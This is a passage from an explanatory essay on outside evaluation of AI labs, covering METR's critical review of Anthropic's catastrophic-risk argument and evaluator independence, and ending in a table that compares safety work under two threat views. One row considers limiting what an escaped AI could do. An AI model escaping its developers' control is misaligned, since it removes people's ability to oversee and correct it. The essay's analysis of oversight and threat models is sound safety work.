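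### Does it make the labs look safer than they are?

A company can also use an outside evaluation as advertising, by mentioning that independent experts examined its model without saying much about what they found. The evaluator has an incentive to soften its criticism because it wants to be invited back, and the companies in METR's exercise knew they could leave.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It has criticized these companies in public. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this argument with access to private material and said that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR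 thought it showed little because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

That review is good evidence that an evaluator can stay independent while depending on a company's cooperation, but not that every criticism reaches the public. Evaluators could protect themselves by agreeing in advance on what they will publish and announcing when a company withdraws. Laws that require audits would help more, because a company could no longer avoid a critical evaluator by refusing all access.

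The table compares these activities under the two views, assuming that researchers do them well.

| Activity | If only leading labs can create dangerous AGI | If a weakly competent developer also could | Helps under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced safety methods for leading labs | Helps a lot if the labs adopt them | Helps little unless others can use them | No |
| Evaluating unreleased models with a lab's cooperation | Helps, though the lab controls access | Misses developers who refuse | No |
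| Joining a leading lab | Helps if the researcher can influence decisions | Helps only through what the lab shares | No |
| Testing open-weight models after release | Helps little | Warns users and governments, but too late to recall the model | No |
| Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data | Adds a safeguard against misuse of closed models | Limits what people can do with downloaded models | Yes |
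| Making safety methods cheap and easy to use | Helps if labs don't spend the savings on speed | Helps most when built into common tools | Yes |
| Repairing vulnerable software | Limits what a leading lab's escaped AI can do | Limits what anyone's AI can do | Yes |
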